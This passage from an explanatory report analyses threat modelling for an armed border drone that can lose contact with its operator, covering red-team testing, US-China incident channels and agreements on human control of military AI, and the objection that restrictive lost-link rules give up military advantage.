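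People also behave differently in a test. An operator who knows there is a red team will be suspicious of every truck, while an operator on a real border may have seen nothing unusual for eight months. Testers could reduce this difference by making deceptions rare, for example by giving the red team ten to use over 200 routine patrols. Letting the red team choose the nights would also allow testers to estimate directly how much timing matters, which they can't do with a fixed schedule.

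A test range cannot reproduce how the neighbouring government would react. Wargames can suggest how its officials might respond, but the 25 percent estimate in the last branch of the tree will remain a judgement. People who know that government should make the estimate and revise it when relations change.

### Agreements and channels between governments

Governments can reduce that 25 percent by agreeing in advance how to handle accidents. The usual model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, agreed on signals and arranged to meet regularly to discuss incidents. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems.

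For the border drone, the two neighbours might agree on a radio signal that means "this aircraft has lost contact with its operator". Civil aviation already has a transponder code for that purpose. The neighbour could then keep its people away from the drone or shoot it down without treating the flight as an invasion. But a government could also send the signal to disguise an attack. The agreement might therefore require any drone that sends the signal to turn for home. If the drone kept going, the neighbour would no longer have to assume the flight was an accident.

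The United States and China already have military channels that could handle such an incident. *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that officers met in November to review their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. A separate group on crisis communication had met in Washington earlier that month.

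In September 2026 the two governments also agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The Chinese text refers to "AI incidents" and the American one to "SI incidents", because the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence". Neither text, as quoted, defines an incident.

By late November there was no public sign that the channel was working. On 11 November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) still described it as something the next round of talks would create. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements didn't cover who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, dated the talks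 to 27 November.

The channel may not suit a drone incident even once it exists. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue, and officials are preparing it through the two countries' trade talks. The alerts Bessent has described concern serious incidents involving a country's AI models. An officer who has lost contact with an armed drone needs to reach another officer within minutes. A channel between economic officials could add delay unless it is connected to military channels.

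According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the 2024 Biden–Xi statement promised human control over nuclear weapons. Bessent claims that Trump and Xi reached a much broader understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

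That understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's foreign ministry said only that AI should remain under human control and didn't mention limits on weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it. Centrum.cz points out that it is unclear whether a person would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. If approving the operation is enough, the border drone would comply despite its permissive lost-link behaviour, because an officer orders every patrol. The understanding would then not reduce the number of incidents in the event tree.

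### Objections to threat modelling

The probabilities are guesses, and their errors multiply. If each of the four rates in the first version of the tree could be anywhere from half to double its stated value, the expected number of incidents could range from 0.009 to 2.4. The figure of 0.15 is therefore too uncertain to give a minister as a forecast.

The comparison between safeguards is much less sensitive to these guesses. If the restrictive lost-link rule failed to stop 20 percent of attacks instead of 5 percent, it would still prevent more incidents than independent sensors. To match the rule as shown in the table, the sensors would have to cut the error rate from 20 percent to 1 percent. But logs and manual fallback would tie if the logs were half as persuasive as assumed, and change places if they were any less persuasive. The army therefore shouldn't rely on the order of those two.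 The exercise also makes people describe how an error could lead to a conflict. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that such concrete scenarios are still lacking.

Another objection is that threat models turn into checklists. An office can fill in every heading, file the document and never consider that the jammer and the decoy might belong to the same opponent. This often happens to safety paperwork. It is less likely if each entry lists the evidence that would change it, such as the capture of a drone or a new type of jammer, and if a red team that had no part in writing the model tries to prove it wrong. The commander also needs to have agreed in advance to ground the drone or tighten its rules if the red team succeeds, because otherwise the test becomes a formality too.

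The most serious objection to the restrictive rule is that it sacrifices military advantage. Suppose the drone would have stopped a real raid on six of the 60 patrols without a link. The rule gives up those six successes. If the opponent jams to deceive, the rule also prevents about 1.4 incidents, so it is worthwhile if one incident is more than about four times as bad as one missed raid. If deception is unrelated to jamming, the rule prevents only 0.14 incidents, and an incident would have to be about 42 times as bad. Counting the people killed in wrong attacks, whom these figures leave out, would strengthen the case for the rule.

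On a border between two countries at peace, an incident that could start a war may well be more than 42 times as bad as a missed raid, particularly if soldiers can cover the road instead. Once the countries are at war, the same kind of incident threatens peace much less, so the same army might reasonably let the drone attack without a link in an area where it expects no civilians.

The objection also assumes that a system fielded sooner will work in the field. Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, warns in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that rushing AI into service to beat China is risky because forces will discover in battle that systems don't work as intended, while the adversary tries to counter them. If a force had come to depend on such a system, its failure could do more harm than the delay for testing would have.
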